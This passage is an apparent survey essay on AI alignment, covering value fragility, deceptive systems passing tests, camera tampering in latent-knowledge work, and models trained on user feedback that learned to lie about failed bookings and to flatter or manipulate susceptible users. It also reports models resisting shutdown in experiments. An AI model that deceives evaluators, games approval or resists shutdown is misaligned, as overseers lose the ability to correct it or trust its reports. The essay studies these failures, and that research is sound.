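Here p is the chance that a capable system could bring about a given outcome, averaged over the circumstances it might face, and V is the lowest acceptable result. W is roughly how well people would do if the system pursued a goal unrelated to them. A small p makes the bound large because the goal has to cover many outcomes in case the preferred ones are unattainable.

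How large the bound is depends on p, V and W. If p is one in a billion, V is 0.5 and W is 0.001, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is small compared with the text developers use to train language models. Marklund and colleagues expect the true requirement to be far larger, because they think describing even one safe outcome could take terabytes.

Their theorem also assumes that knowing how good one outcome is doesn't help predict how good any other is. They relax this by grouping similar outcomes together, but knowing about one group still doesn't help predict the others. People's preferences are more regular. Anyone who learns that people dislike power cuts can guess that they would also dislike losing their water supply. The theorem is therefore good evidence that a list of prohibitions will not be enough, but weaker evidence against a system that has learned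 the general pattern of what people want.

### How exact the values must be

Yudkowsky argued in "Value is Fragile" (2009) that getting most of human values right could still lead to a worthless future. In his best-known example, a mind that shared every human value except boredom, the wish for variety, might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. He claimed that losing any one of several values would be enough to ruin the future, though not that every omission would be this bad.

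Grace disputed this in her 2022 essay on counterarguments. She pointed out that a human face is also complicated, and a picture without a nose is badly wrong, yet image generators learn to draw convincing faces from examples, without anyone listing every facial feature. An AI system might learn human values in the same way. She added that people's values differ, so human values cover a range. If a system's values fell within that range, its rule might be no worse than rule by some other person.

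The comparison is imperfect because an image generator produces typical faces, while a powerful system pursuing a goal looks for whatever scores best. Searching for the picture that a face-recognition program rates most highly can produce a pattern that no person would call a face. The over-optimised language models went wrong in much the same way. Learned values may therefore be close enough for a system that acts roughly as a decent person would, but not for one that searches every possible plan for the best score. Grace also doubted that advanced systems would pursue their goals so single-mindedly.

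The earlier example helps show which errors matter. Suppose the designers remember c but give it the wrong weight, so that the system maximises ln a + ln b + w ln c. This time the system is powerful enough to divide all 30 units in any way.

| Weight w on c | Units the system leaves in c | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 10 | 6.91 |
| 0.9 | 9.3 | 6.90 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6.76 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 5.68 |
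| 0.01 | 0.15 | 3.50 |
| 0 | As little as possible | No lower limit |

Even with unlimited power, a system that cares half as much about c as people do leaves them only 0.15 worse off. This supports Grace's view, because a system that learned from a vast amount of human writing seems more likely to give something the wrong weight than to leave it out.

But the result depends on the system having learned that returns diminish. If it maximised a + b + 0.9c instead, it would take everything from c, because a unit of a or b would always be worth slightly more to it. The outcome would be disastrous even though the weights were nearly correct. The kind of error therefore matters as well as its size. A powerful system's goals can contain large errors of some kinds without causing disaster, but hardly any error of other kinds, and nobody yet knows which kinds training tends to produce.

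Language models have changed the debate since 2009. In "Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument" (2023), Matthew Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already judge everyday moral questions about as well as most people, which suggested that human values were easier to specify than Yudkowsky and his colleagues had implied. They replied that they had always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the difficulty was making it care about them. Barnett's evidence is still relevant, because developers could use a model's moral judgement as the goal for another system. That judgement would then be a proxy too, and the system pursuing it would test it for mistakes much more thoroughly than people do in conversation.

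### Only one attempt

Engineers usually find errors by testing, but developers must test an AI system before it has power over civilisation. In the first table, a developer who tests a system that can move 2 units will measure a loss of 0.03. If the developer assumes that loss grows in proportion to power, they will expect a loss of about 0.16 from a system that can move 9.99 units, but the actual loss would be 6.1. The system's goal and method are the same in both cases, so it has not deceived anybody.

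A patient deceiver, like Christiano's influence-seeking systems, would make the tests even less informative, because it would pass them all just as a safe system does. If it had a 1% chance of making a revealing mistake in each test, 300 independent tests would have a 95% chance of catching it. Testing is therefore quite useful against a system that is careless or not yet very skilled at hiding its aims, but much less useful against the systems that would be most dangerous.

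Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so advanced that humanity could not recover from a failure. They point out that developers have not solved easier problems, such as stopping users from tricking models into breaking their rules. Those unsolved problems are evidence that present methods are unreliable, but they cannot show that new kinds of failure will appear later.

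In "On 'first critical tries' in AI alignment" (2024), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith ties a critical try to the first time AI systems are able to disempower humanity if they try, and distinguishes four ways this could happen.

- One system could take over without help from any other.
- Several systems could take over by coordinating, and would be able to coordinate.
- Many systems could disempower people by seeking power at about the same time, without any coordination.
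- The same could happen over a much longer period.

Carlsmith thinks people could plausibly prevent any single system from ever reaching the first position, and that they should try. The other three would be harder to avoid if superhuman systems were working throughout the economy. So there need not be a single moment when everything depends on one system, and keeping each system fairly weak would not be enough if they all shared the same fault.

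Christiano accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but in "Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer" (2022) he argued that they can learn from earlier failures. Weaker systems will make mistakes that people survive, and researchers can study those mistakes, deliberately create failures in the laboratory and improve their methods. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI contained and investigated, is one such survivable failure.

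The first table partly supports this reply. If the system's power grew by 2 units at a time, people would see losses of 0.03, 0.15, 0.39 and then 0.94, and would have several chances to discover that the goal omits c. If it jumped from 2 units to 9.99 between tests, they would have almost no warning. Gradual growth also doesn't help if a company sees the early losses and accepts them, or corrects each symptom without changing the goal. Someone must also measure c, because a developer who tracked only a and b would see steady improvement all the way down the table.

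## When human approval stops being a reliable test

People can correct a system's goal only if they notice that something they care about is getting worse. Most alignment methods rely on human judgement in this way, including reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training on people's preferences described earlier. A system skilled at manipulation could earn high ratings without doing anything good, either by giving people a false picture of the world or by changing what they want. Better information could correct a false picture, but it would not be enough to undo a change in preferences, because someone can know all the facts and still want what the system taught them to want.

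### A camera that shows a false picture

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes an imaginary AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system searches for the actions that lead to the best-rated ones. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the video. The chosen plan might therefore replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. This could happen even if the system had no wish to deceive anybody, because a false video of a safe diamond gets the same rating as a true one.

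More cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues do not want to rely on them. A capable enough system might fool them all, and people would need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system guarding it. They would rather get the information from the system itself. If it correctly predicts that the camera will go on showing a diamond after a theft, its calculations must reflect the tampering. This is *latent knowledge*, information that a model uses but does not report. If people could train an extra component, a "reporter", to say truthfully whether the diamond was still there, they could reject a bad plan without understanding how it worked.

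The reporter is hard to train because people can give it reliable answers only for simple cases, such as videos in which a weak AI system ran the vault and any tampering was obvious. Two different kinds of reporter would do well on those cases. A *direct translator* finds the relevant facts in the system's calculations and puts them into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and reports that. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, which is when people most need an accurate report.

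If the training answers are all correct, the translator and the simulator score equally well, and nobody knows which one training would produce. The simulator scores better when some answers are wrong. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and get 100 wrong. A perfect simulator would match all 10,000 labels, including the mistakes, but a perfect translator would match only 9,900.

Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by playing a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" describes a situation where it would fail. Any possible situation counts, however unlikely, so a method that fails this test could still work in practice.

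*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied a similar problem with real human evaluators. Under an imperfect reward, models learned to persuade the evaluators even when the models' answers were wrong. When the researchers then rewarded only correct answers and programs that passed every test, the models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question-answering task, the models' explanations were unconvincing, so evaluators often said they were unsure. Human approval can therefore reward persuasive mistakes and undervalue correct answers that are badly explained.

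### Reading what a model knows

Researchers have since found that models often contain correct information they do not express. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites evidence that models can estimate whether their own answers are right, and that some patterns in their internal activity track the truth even without labelled examples. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes work on "quirky" language models in which simple probes (formulas applied to a model's internal activity) recovered the right answer when the model's output was wrong.

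Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One model, for example, replied as if it knew the user was a woman but denied knowing this when asked. An AI investigator guessed the secret better with many of the team's techniques than with simple methods. The most effective techniques, which were surprisingly crude, involved writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting it continue.

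*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes telling a model during training how good its supervision is, and later asking it to behave as it would under an ideal evaluator. This works only if the model correctly extends the pattern to a standard of supervision it has never experienced.

In Cywiński and colleagues' experiments, the researchers knew the secret and could check whether they had found it. The vault problem concerns questions whose answers nobody knows. A probe trained on human labels might detect what people believe instead of what is true, just as a human simulator would. The experiments are good evidence that hidden knowledge exists and that people can sometimes uncover it, but they do not show that people could trust the result without another way to check it.

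Even a perfectly truthful reporter would leave part of the problem unsolved. It could warn people that a plan would change what they wanted, but they would still have to decide whether to judge the plan by their old preferences or their new ones.

### Which preferences should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines that decision. In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse if she ever asks for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to order fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might find it easier to soothe her worries about health than to improve her diet. She would end up content, although the earlier Alice would have been horrified.

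Let θₜ stand for a person's preferences at time t, and let R(x, θ) be the score that someone with preferences θ gives to an event x. Over n periods, with events x₁ to xₙ, an AI system could try to maximise any of three totals:

- by initial preferences: the sum of R(xₜ, θ₀);
- moment by moment: the sum of R(xₜ, θₜ);
- by final preferences: the sum of R(xₜ, θₙ).

If preferences never change, the totals are equal. Carroll and colleagues use a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show how the totals can differ. Derek longs to be a poet but will not write unless his assistant encourages him. Once he becomes a poet, he hates it. If the encouragement stops, he gives up poetry and then longs to be a poet again.

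These numbers are invented to keep the calculation simple. The assistant plans for three years. Ambitious Derek rates a year of poetry +10, unhappy Derek rates it −10, and both rate an ordinary year 0. Derek is unhappy in every year he writes poetry.

| Plan | Initial preferences | Moment by moment | Final preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never encourage him | 0 | **0** | 0 |
| Encourage him for two years, then stop | 20 | −20 | **20** |
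| Encourage him for all three years | **30** | −30 | −30 |

Each standard leads to a different plan. The best plan by his initial preferences keeps him miserable for three years for the sake of an ambition he has lost. The best plan by his final preferences makes him miserable for only two years, so that his ambition returns in time for him to approve of what happened.

Moment-by-moment judgement looks sensible here but fails in another case. Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, though he would come to want them if he saw them. The system loses 100 points for showing him the first one and gains 100 for each later one, so over three or more steps it scores higher by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues prove more generally that, in a simple class of cases with two sets of preferences, a system that plans far enough ahead will change a person if the changed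 person can give higher scores on average than the unchanged person ever would.

Making the system plan less far ahead removes some of these incentives but can create others. Clickbait, for example, gains attention immediately and loses trust later, so a short-sighted system has more reason to use it. Judging the system by Bob's initial preferences would protect him if he started out disliking conspiracy theories, but if he already believed them, it would keep him believing. Asking him again later might not help, since he would probably repeat the preference the system had maintained.

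Carroll and colleagues then change the story but keep the numbers from Bob's case. Diana is tired and scrolling on her sofa, and does not want her AI personal trainer to bother her. If it gets her to exercise anyway, she feels energetic and wants it to do so again. Many people would accept the trainer but object to the conspiracy theories in Bob's case. Because the numbers are identical, no formula that uses only them can treat the two cases differently. A designer would need to know more about how the change happened and what it did to the person.

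The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds that each either permits objectionable influence or is too cautious. The most cautious allows the system to act only if every version of the person that could result would consider this at least as good as inaction. That protects Bob, but it rules out Diana's trainer, because Diana objects when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without having solved this problem.

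They regard ordinary RLHF as similar to judging by final preferences, because raters assess an answer after reading it. By then, flattery, an authoritative tone or concealed information may have influenced them. The influence may last only a few minutes, but that is long enough to affect the rating.

### Models trained to please simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a model might learn if its users supplied the reward. They trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, a chatbot acted as a therapist, and users rewarded it for supporting harmful desires such as drug use. In another, a chatbot tried to book tickets with a tool that failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to give bad ratings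 if the chatbot admitted it. The main model already had safety training, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage the harmful behaviour and to claim that bookings had succeeded.

Real therapy clients would not all reward encouragement to take drugs, so another version of the experiment included only 2% of users who did. The model learned to recognise these users from their background details. It encouraged them to take drugs and gave nearly everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A longer test might not have caught the behaviour either, because adding questions doesn't help if the test includes no susceptible users.

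Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They first added ordinary safety data to the training data. Even when it made up 75% of the total, it did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, but it made the model look better on the tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This worked in some settings, but the booking chatbot replaced lying with a subtler tactic, asking users whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather.

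The researchers also let a model trained in the therapy setting write out its reasoning privately before it replied. In this reasoning, the model nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. That justification may not have been the real cause of its behaviour, but someone who checked the reasoning only for openly malicious plans would have found few.

These experiments used no real users, and the researchers designed the situations so that bad behaviour would earn good ratings. They show what training can produce under those conditions, but not how often commercial systems behave this way. Training over longer conversations was unstable and did not make the harm noticeably worse.

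### Flattery in deployed systems

Deployed chatbots show a milder fault called *sycophancy*, or excessive agreement and flattery. OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because of this fault. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) cites a document that records the withdrawal and a training signal meant to reduce sycophancy.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when users described deception or illegal acts. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, a single interaction with a flattering model made people less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

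In an experiment described in their 2025 preprint, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. Those who talked to the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and about half a point less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers higher in quality and trusted it more. A developer who relied on participants' ratings of the answers would have chosen the model that made them worse at judging their own behaviour. *SWAY* (2026) cites other research in which flattery made people more confident without necessarily bringing them closer to the truth.

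Replacing users' ratings with a reward model may not be enough. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave higher approval to potentially disempowering conversations with Claude. They also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes scored the more disempowering reply higher. They note that this could reflect a weakness in using short-term preferences, or a lasting human wish to defer to someone else.

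It is unclear whether the problem will grow as models become more capable. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews conflicting evidence on whether sycophancy comes from the original training text or later training on preferences. One comparison of 17 models found that alignment training increased sycophancy, while greater size and reasoning training made models more resistant to it. None of these studies found a deployed system that singled out susceptible users as Williams and colleagues' model did.

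### What would make influence legitimate

A rule against all influence would forbid teaching and therapy, so a usable standard has to distinguish acceptable influence from unacceptable influence. Four plausible conditions for acceptable influence are that it is disclosed, that the people influenced endorse it on reflection, that they are free to leave, and that they can still disagree. Schoolteachers and therapists are useful test cases because most people accept that they may change others deeply. An imaginary adviser who is always right is a harder case because nobody could complain about the results.

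A therapist can satisfy *disclosure* by explaining the treatment's aim and methods. A teacher can publish the syllabus, but a six-year-old cannot understand what an education will do to her, so her parents have to judge for her. The perfect adviser could disclose everything and still leave its client uninformed if the reasons were too long or difficult to follow. Disclosure also gives limited protection, since the writing assistants discussed earlier shifted people's opinions despite a warning about bias.

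*Endorsement on reflection* means that people approve of the change after thinking about it carefully. Many adults are glad that a teacher made them learn mathematics. But Bob may also be glad that he discovered conspiracy theories, and, as with cultural steering, the influence may have produced his approval. Approval carries more weight if the person has since heard good arguments on the other side from someone independent.

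Therapy offers a partial answer to this difficulty. Sharma and colleagues draw on the psychologist Carl Rogers, who wanted therapists to help clients recover their own values instead of supplying new ones. A client's later regret can show that the therapist failed to do this, but the absence of regret proves little. A superintelligent adviser would win endorsement easily, because its advice would always turn out well. That record is a good reason to trust it if success means that a medicine cures the patient, but not if success means that the client ends up satisfied, because the adviser could succeed every time by changing what satisfies the client.

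Therapy clients are normally free to leave, although a client who has become dependent may not be able to. Schoolchildren often don't have that freedom at all, but compulsory schooling is more acceptable because it ends and because pupils meet other adults in the meantime. Firms could leave a superintelligent adviser, but those that did would lose ground to competitors, just as firms that insist on close human supervision do. A whole society could therefore be unable to leave in practice, even if every contract had a cancellation clause.

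The *ability to disagree* requires the skill to judge advice and some information that the adviser does not control. Good teachers do the most to build this ability, because they show pupils how to check a proof or a source, including the teacher's own. A therapist undermines it by treating every objection as a symptom. Sharma and colleagues argue that deferring to an expert is not harmful in itself, and neither is losing a skill, unless people need that skill to see the world accurately and act on their own values. Someone who relies on satellite navigation, for example, has not lost anything important by forgetting how to steer by the stars.

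Clients of a superintelligent adviser would have little reason to keep the skill of checking its advice. As long as the adviser is always right, every disagreement with it is a mistake and every check is wasted effort. Suppose it then starts to give bad advice once in every hundred decisions, and a client still checks one decision in twenty. Even if each check is perfect, the client will take an average of 2,000 decisions to catch an error, and will have followed about 19 other pieces of bad advice by then. A client who has stopped checking will not find out at all, unless the harm becomes obvious some other way.

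## What an alignment solution would have to guarantee

Carlsmith's *What is it to solve the alignment problem?* defines success by two goals, safety and benefits. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems seek power against their makers' and users' intentions and become the dominant actors on the planet. Benefits means that some people have access to most of the good that superintelligence could do, such as curing diseases. But pursuing the benefits can lead to a failure of safety. In an earlier version, *What is it to solve the alignment problem? (Notes)*, Carlsmith wrote of avoiding "a bad form of AI takeover". He now prefers "loss of control", because many systems with different goals could disempower people without coordinating.

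By his definitions, people *solve* the problem if they achieve both goals, build superintelligent agents, and can safely get those agents to use their main abilities. They *avoid* it if they build no such agents, perhaps getting similar benefits from narrower systems. They *handle* it if they build the agents but can safely use them only for limited jobs, such as mathematics. He would accept safety without the benefits if necessary.

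This standard does not require safety to last forever, extend to the most powerful systems possible, or survive competition with completely reckless developers. The system does not have to share all of people's values, but it must be willing to help make its successors safe. Carlsmith also rejects the assumption that an aligned system must be trustworthy no matter how much power it has, because people can restrict what it can do as well as shape what it wants.

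That is a challenge to the conclusion that alignment must hold even when a system has civilisation-scale power. The chance of disaster is

(chance that the system gets such power) × (chance that it then misuses it).

Designers who want this to be below one in 10,000 could make either factor that small, or reduce both below one in 100. But as the system grows more capable, it becomes harder to keep its chance of getting power small, and if premise 2 is right, a superintelligence may need only ordinary access. Restrictions can therefore reduce how reliable a system's motives must be, but it isn't safe to rely on restrictions alone.

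### Proof, probability and safety cases

A guarantee could be a mathematical proof, a very low probability of failure, or a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, so it is only as reliable as they are. If there is a 5% chance that the assumptions are wrong about the world in some way that matters, the proof alone cannot show that the risk is below 5%.

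Testing can put an upper limit on the probability of failure. If a system passes n independent tests without failing, its failure rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than one action in a million would be disastrous takes about three million tests without a failure, and the tests must resemble the conditions of real use. Developers cannot create such tests for a system with power over civilisation, for the reasons under "Why power makes small errors in goals dangerous".

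A safety case can combine proofs and tests with arguments about untested conditions. If the case depends on ten independent steps, each with a 99% chance of being sound, the whole argument has only about a 90% chance. Scher and colleagues note that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times smaller than a 10% chance of extinction. For an overall risk of one in a thousand, each of the ten steps would need to be about 99.99% reliable.

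### Values that people could trust with unlimited power

The most ambitious guarantee is that the system's goals match what people would want after careful reflection. The system would then have no reason to misuse its power, so premise 4 would fail. It should also pass Yudkowsky's omnipotence test.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied how close to correct a system's values would have to be. Suppose the world has N possible states, none of which people consider perfect, and training makes the system agree with people about the value of all but a fraction β of them. They proved that a system that would bring about the worst state can meet this condition whenever β is at least 1/N, which means that a wrong valuation of a single state can be enough.

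Their example is a railway junction where an AI system controls two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where the last causes a crash. The system agrees about the first three but values the crash at 1. Suppose the probability of each setting is proportional to e^(kg), where g is the system's valuation and k is its power. When k is 0, all settings are equally likely and the average value to people is 0.5. The average is 0.49 when k is 1, 0.26 when k is 10 and less than 0.01 when k is 50. Twenty switches would have more than a million settings, and valuing just one of them wrongly could still be fatal.

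The theorem concerns the worst set of values that could pass the test, and it gives no probability that training would produce them. A system that misjudges one setting in a million won't necessarily misjudge a crash, or rank it above everything else. Carlsmith is also unsure how fragile human values are. Still, the theorem is a good reason not to rely on even a very high measured rate of agreement when the system can search every possibility for the one it ranks highest.

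### Corrigibility

Corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown. It would let people recover from mistakes in the system's goals, so it counters premise 5, that failure is permanent. The 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, adds that a corrigible system must not manipulate its programmers, should repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and must make sure any systems it builds are corrigible too.

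Researchers have studied the simple case of a shutdown button. Suppose a system expects 10 points from its normal work if nobody presses the button, and gets c points for shutting down if somebody does. The chance of a press is 50%. The system could give up 1 point from its normal work to deceive its programmers, which would lower that chance to 10%, or to alarm them, which would raise it to 90%.

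- Leaving them alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5c.
- Deceiving them is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1c, which is better if c is below 7.75.
- Alarming them is worth 0.1 × 9 + 0.9c, which is better if c is above 10.25.

Any reward between 7.75 and 10.25 removes both temptations, but this range shrinks as manipulation takes less effort. For a superintelligence that could manipulate people without effort, only a reward of exactly 10 would work. That reward would make the system indifferent to the button, so it would have no reason to repair it if it broke. Soares and colleagues knew of no design that met all their requirements. They also doubted that penalties for deception would help, because of the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem described earlier. They thought it was a mistake to build a system that searches for ways around its restrictions, even if the search will probably fail.

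*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that researchers have not shown that shutdown is this difficult. An urgent request to shut down is evidence that continuing could be disastrous, and a system that cares about people would take that into account. Thorstad compares this to a pet dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

He also reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided being shut down between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to allow the shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When a Google DeepMind team explained to three leading models how to shut themselves down, the resistance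 disappeared.

Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain much of the resistance. But none of these models had much to gain by resisting, and Thorstad's argument assumes that the system cares what people want. Soares and colleagues describe a system that aims to satisfy everyone and is willing to learn what satisfies them. If it concluded that drugs would satisfy people, it would still resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

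*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a system design and proves safety results about it. The system has five aims: deferring to people, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. The design weights safety above the task. For a single decision, a system that follows these aims exactly will always wait for approval. If it has learned them imperfectly, the upper bound on the probability of a violation rises in proportion to the error.

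The theorem for a series of decisions is much weaker. Let γ be the value the system puts on each step relative to the one before. The theorem's conditions can all hold only if γ is below a tenth, so it covers only systems that hardly look ahead, which are the least likely to plan a takeover. The limit on the chance of a violation over T steps also includes the factor

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ^(T−1),

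which is more than a billion for ten steps. Unless the errors are extraordinarily small, the limit exceeds 100% and excludes nothing.

Nayebi also proves that a corrigible system can still do more harm than good. His guarantee that the system will be beneficial assumes an overseer who refuses every action that looks harmful on the available information. That would be hard for someone supervising a superintelligence, whose plans may be too complicated to judge.

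*Shutdown seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving a system the goal of being shut down, so that it would switch itself off if it escaped control. Soares and colleagues had warned that a system unable to reach its own switch might do something terrible to make people press it. *Shutdown seeking AI* treats this risk as less serious than it sounds. The proposal may be safer for very powerful systems than for weaker ones, because a system able to take over the world could presumably reach the switch.

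### Restricted aims

A system with a modest task may have little to gain from seeking power, so restricting a system's aims challenges premise 4 without requiring anyone to specify all of human values.

*Low-impact* designs penalise side effects. One version gives the system a set of unrelated goals and penalises any action that changes how well it could achieve them. A system that built a molecular factory could achieve many of those goals far better, so the penalty would be large. Many useful inventions would also lead to a large penalty, so designers would have to decide how much change to allow.

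Another approach is to limit a system's interest in the future. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid where touching a button gave them more time. The agents learned to choose at random between a short game and a long one, and to collect as many coins as they could in either. An agent with no preference for a longer game has no reason to resist shutdown. Thorstad objects that such an agent will ignore the button about half the time, however many extra coins a longer game offers. Losing some performance may be worthwhile to keep control of civilisation, but a company that accepts the loss could lose customers to a rival that does not.

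A *quantilizer* limits how hard a system searches for the best action. It starts with a range of actions that people trust on the whole, such as those a human professional might take, and picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q instead of taking the top one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple from a large heap that contains a rotten one, which a random pick would probably miss but hard optimisation might select. Cross and colleagues favour designs of this kind.

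A quantilizer can make an action at most 1/q times as likely as it was in the original distribution, so

chance of disaster ≤ original chance of disaster ÷ q.

If one in a million trusted actions would be disastrous, and the system picks from the best thousandth of them, the risk of disaster is at most one in a thousand per decision. But over 1,000 independent decisions, the risk of at least one disaster could reach 63%.

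The same limit applies to brilliant ideas. If a human professional had one chance in a trillion of writing down the design for a new cure, this quantilizer would produce it at most once in a billion attempts. It could be a much better professional than most people, but it would rarely do the things that people almost never do, and those things are the main reason for wanting a superintelligence. *Embedded Agency* also raises the question of where a trusted distribution would come from. Human behaviour includes fraud and manipulation, so copying it would not exclude them.

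### Mathematical proof about behaviour

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier. The verifier checks a proof that the system's behaviour will meet the specification, or that the probability of failure is no higher than a stated limit. People could then block any plan without such a proof. This would challenge premise 2, because even a system with hostile goals could not act on them. People would not need to understand the system's reasoning, since a simple program can check a proof that no human could have found.

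The method works best where the relevant part of the world is simple. Engineers can prove that a microchip multiplies correctly because they have a nearly complete description of its logic. Nobody has an adequate model of a living cell, let alone of a person reading a message. Proving that a new protein was harmless would require a model that predicted everything the protein might do in the body. Proving that an email was not manipulative would require a model of the reader's beliefs and a precise definition of manipulation. A system that searched for plans that were safe according to the model would also tend to find plans that only seemed safe because the model was wrong, just as the language models described earlier exploited mistakes in their reward models.

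Nayebi proves more generally that no computer program can decide, for every possible AI system and environment, whether the system will ever violate the rules of corrigibility. He considers a system that misbehaves only if some other program eventually finishes, and no program can decide in general whether another will finish. This doesn't rule out proofs about a particular system designed to be easy to check. Nayebi also shows that a program can efficiently check a limited number of steps.

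### Not building such a system yet

People could also agree not to build a superintelligence until one of these guarantees exists. Such an agreement would not refute any of the five premises, but the system they describe would not be built.

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The largest run in Epoch AI's estimates used about 500 times the 10²⁴ limit. Existing models could stay in use, but anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility.

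The agreement would also ban some research, because better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. After five years at that rate, a training run at the legal limit would achieve as much as one 243 times as large does today.

Scher and colleagues would not rely on defensive technology instead, because a superintelligence might create new kinds of threat, such as advanced nanotechnology or new methods of psychological manipulation, before anyone had a defence. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They admit that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist, and that governments could abuse the monitoring.

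The ban could end once alignment researchers had succeeded for several years, experts agreed that the methods worked, and strong controls on misuse were in place. But those successes would have been on systems too weak to take over, so the ban would give researchers time to find a guarantee without showing them how to recognise one.

### How the guarantees compare

The table assumes that each guarantee works as its supporters intend.

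| Guarantee | Nanotechnology | Manipulation | Institutions | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy values | The system would not use it to harm people | Covered if its values distinguish fair influence from unfair | Covered if it values people's self-government | Covered if it values people's freedom to change their minds |
| Corrigibility | People can stop a project that they notice | Protects overseers, but not necessarily anyone else | Protects whoever controls the system | People may see no reason to intervene |
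| Restricted aims | Strong, because building such machines is far from normal activity | Weaker, because a manipulative message can look ordinary | Limits each system, but many small tasks can add up | Weak, because small effects can accumulate |
| Mathematical proof | Possible for some equipment, but not for unfamiliar biology | Needs a model of the human mind | Needs a model of society | Needs a model of society over generations |
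| Not building it yet | Prevents superintelligent research | Leaves present chatbots in use | Leaves present automation in use | Leaves present chatbots in use |

Nanotechnology is the easiest route to guard against, because a molecular factory is a recognisable object and most people would agree that an AI system should not build one in secret. Protection is weakest against cultural influence, where the harm may consist of many conversations that are each acceptable. Trustworthy values are the only guarantee that could cover every route fully, but they are the hardest to verify. Designers would therefore want to combine several guarantees. For example, a quantilizer with an off switch is safer than either precaution alone, provided no single mistake would defeat both.

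### Why obedience is not enough

Corrigibility protects the people who control the system. Carlsmith does not count it as a loss of control if a doomsday cult builds an AI system to destroy the world and the system does so, or if a dictator's AI general invades another country on the dictator's orders. It would count if the general refused to give back command of the army. Carlsmith also excludes voluntary handovers of power. This reasonably separates a technical problem from a political one, but it means that a complete technical solution could still leave most people powerless.

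Sienicki and Sienicki note that harmful human use can begin with a system that works exactly as intended. Obedient systems could serve either a coup or gradual disempowerment, as described under "Control of institutions".

Laws would have to specify who may command a superintelligence and which orders it must refuse. A system could refuse to help with a coup and still be corrigible enough to let an authorised person switch it off, since it cannot carry out a coup while it is off. Accepting modification is more dangerous, because plotters could use it to remove the refusal.

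The law could therefore let any one of five officials shut the system down but require four to approve a modification. If each official had an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least four were corrupt would be about one in 2,200. A leader who appointed all five could easily remove that protection.

To prevent gradual disempowerment, the law would also have to preserve people's bargaining power once the economy no longer needed their work. People would need the authority to reverse decisions they had delegated, and the skills and independent information to know when to do so.

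Competition would have to keep any one owner's system from overpowering all the others, and provide independent systems that could check one another. But competition also rewards developers who drop burdensome safeguards. Carlsmith therefore asks for safety whose burden is low enough, given the actual competitors, to prevent a loss of control. A safeguard that made a system a thousand times slower would be hard to sustain if rivals did without it.

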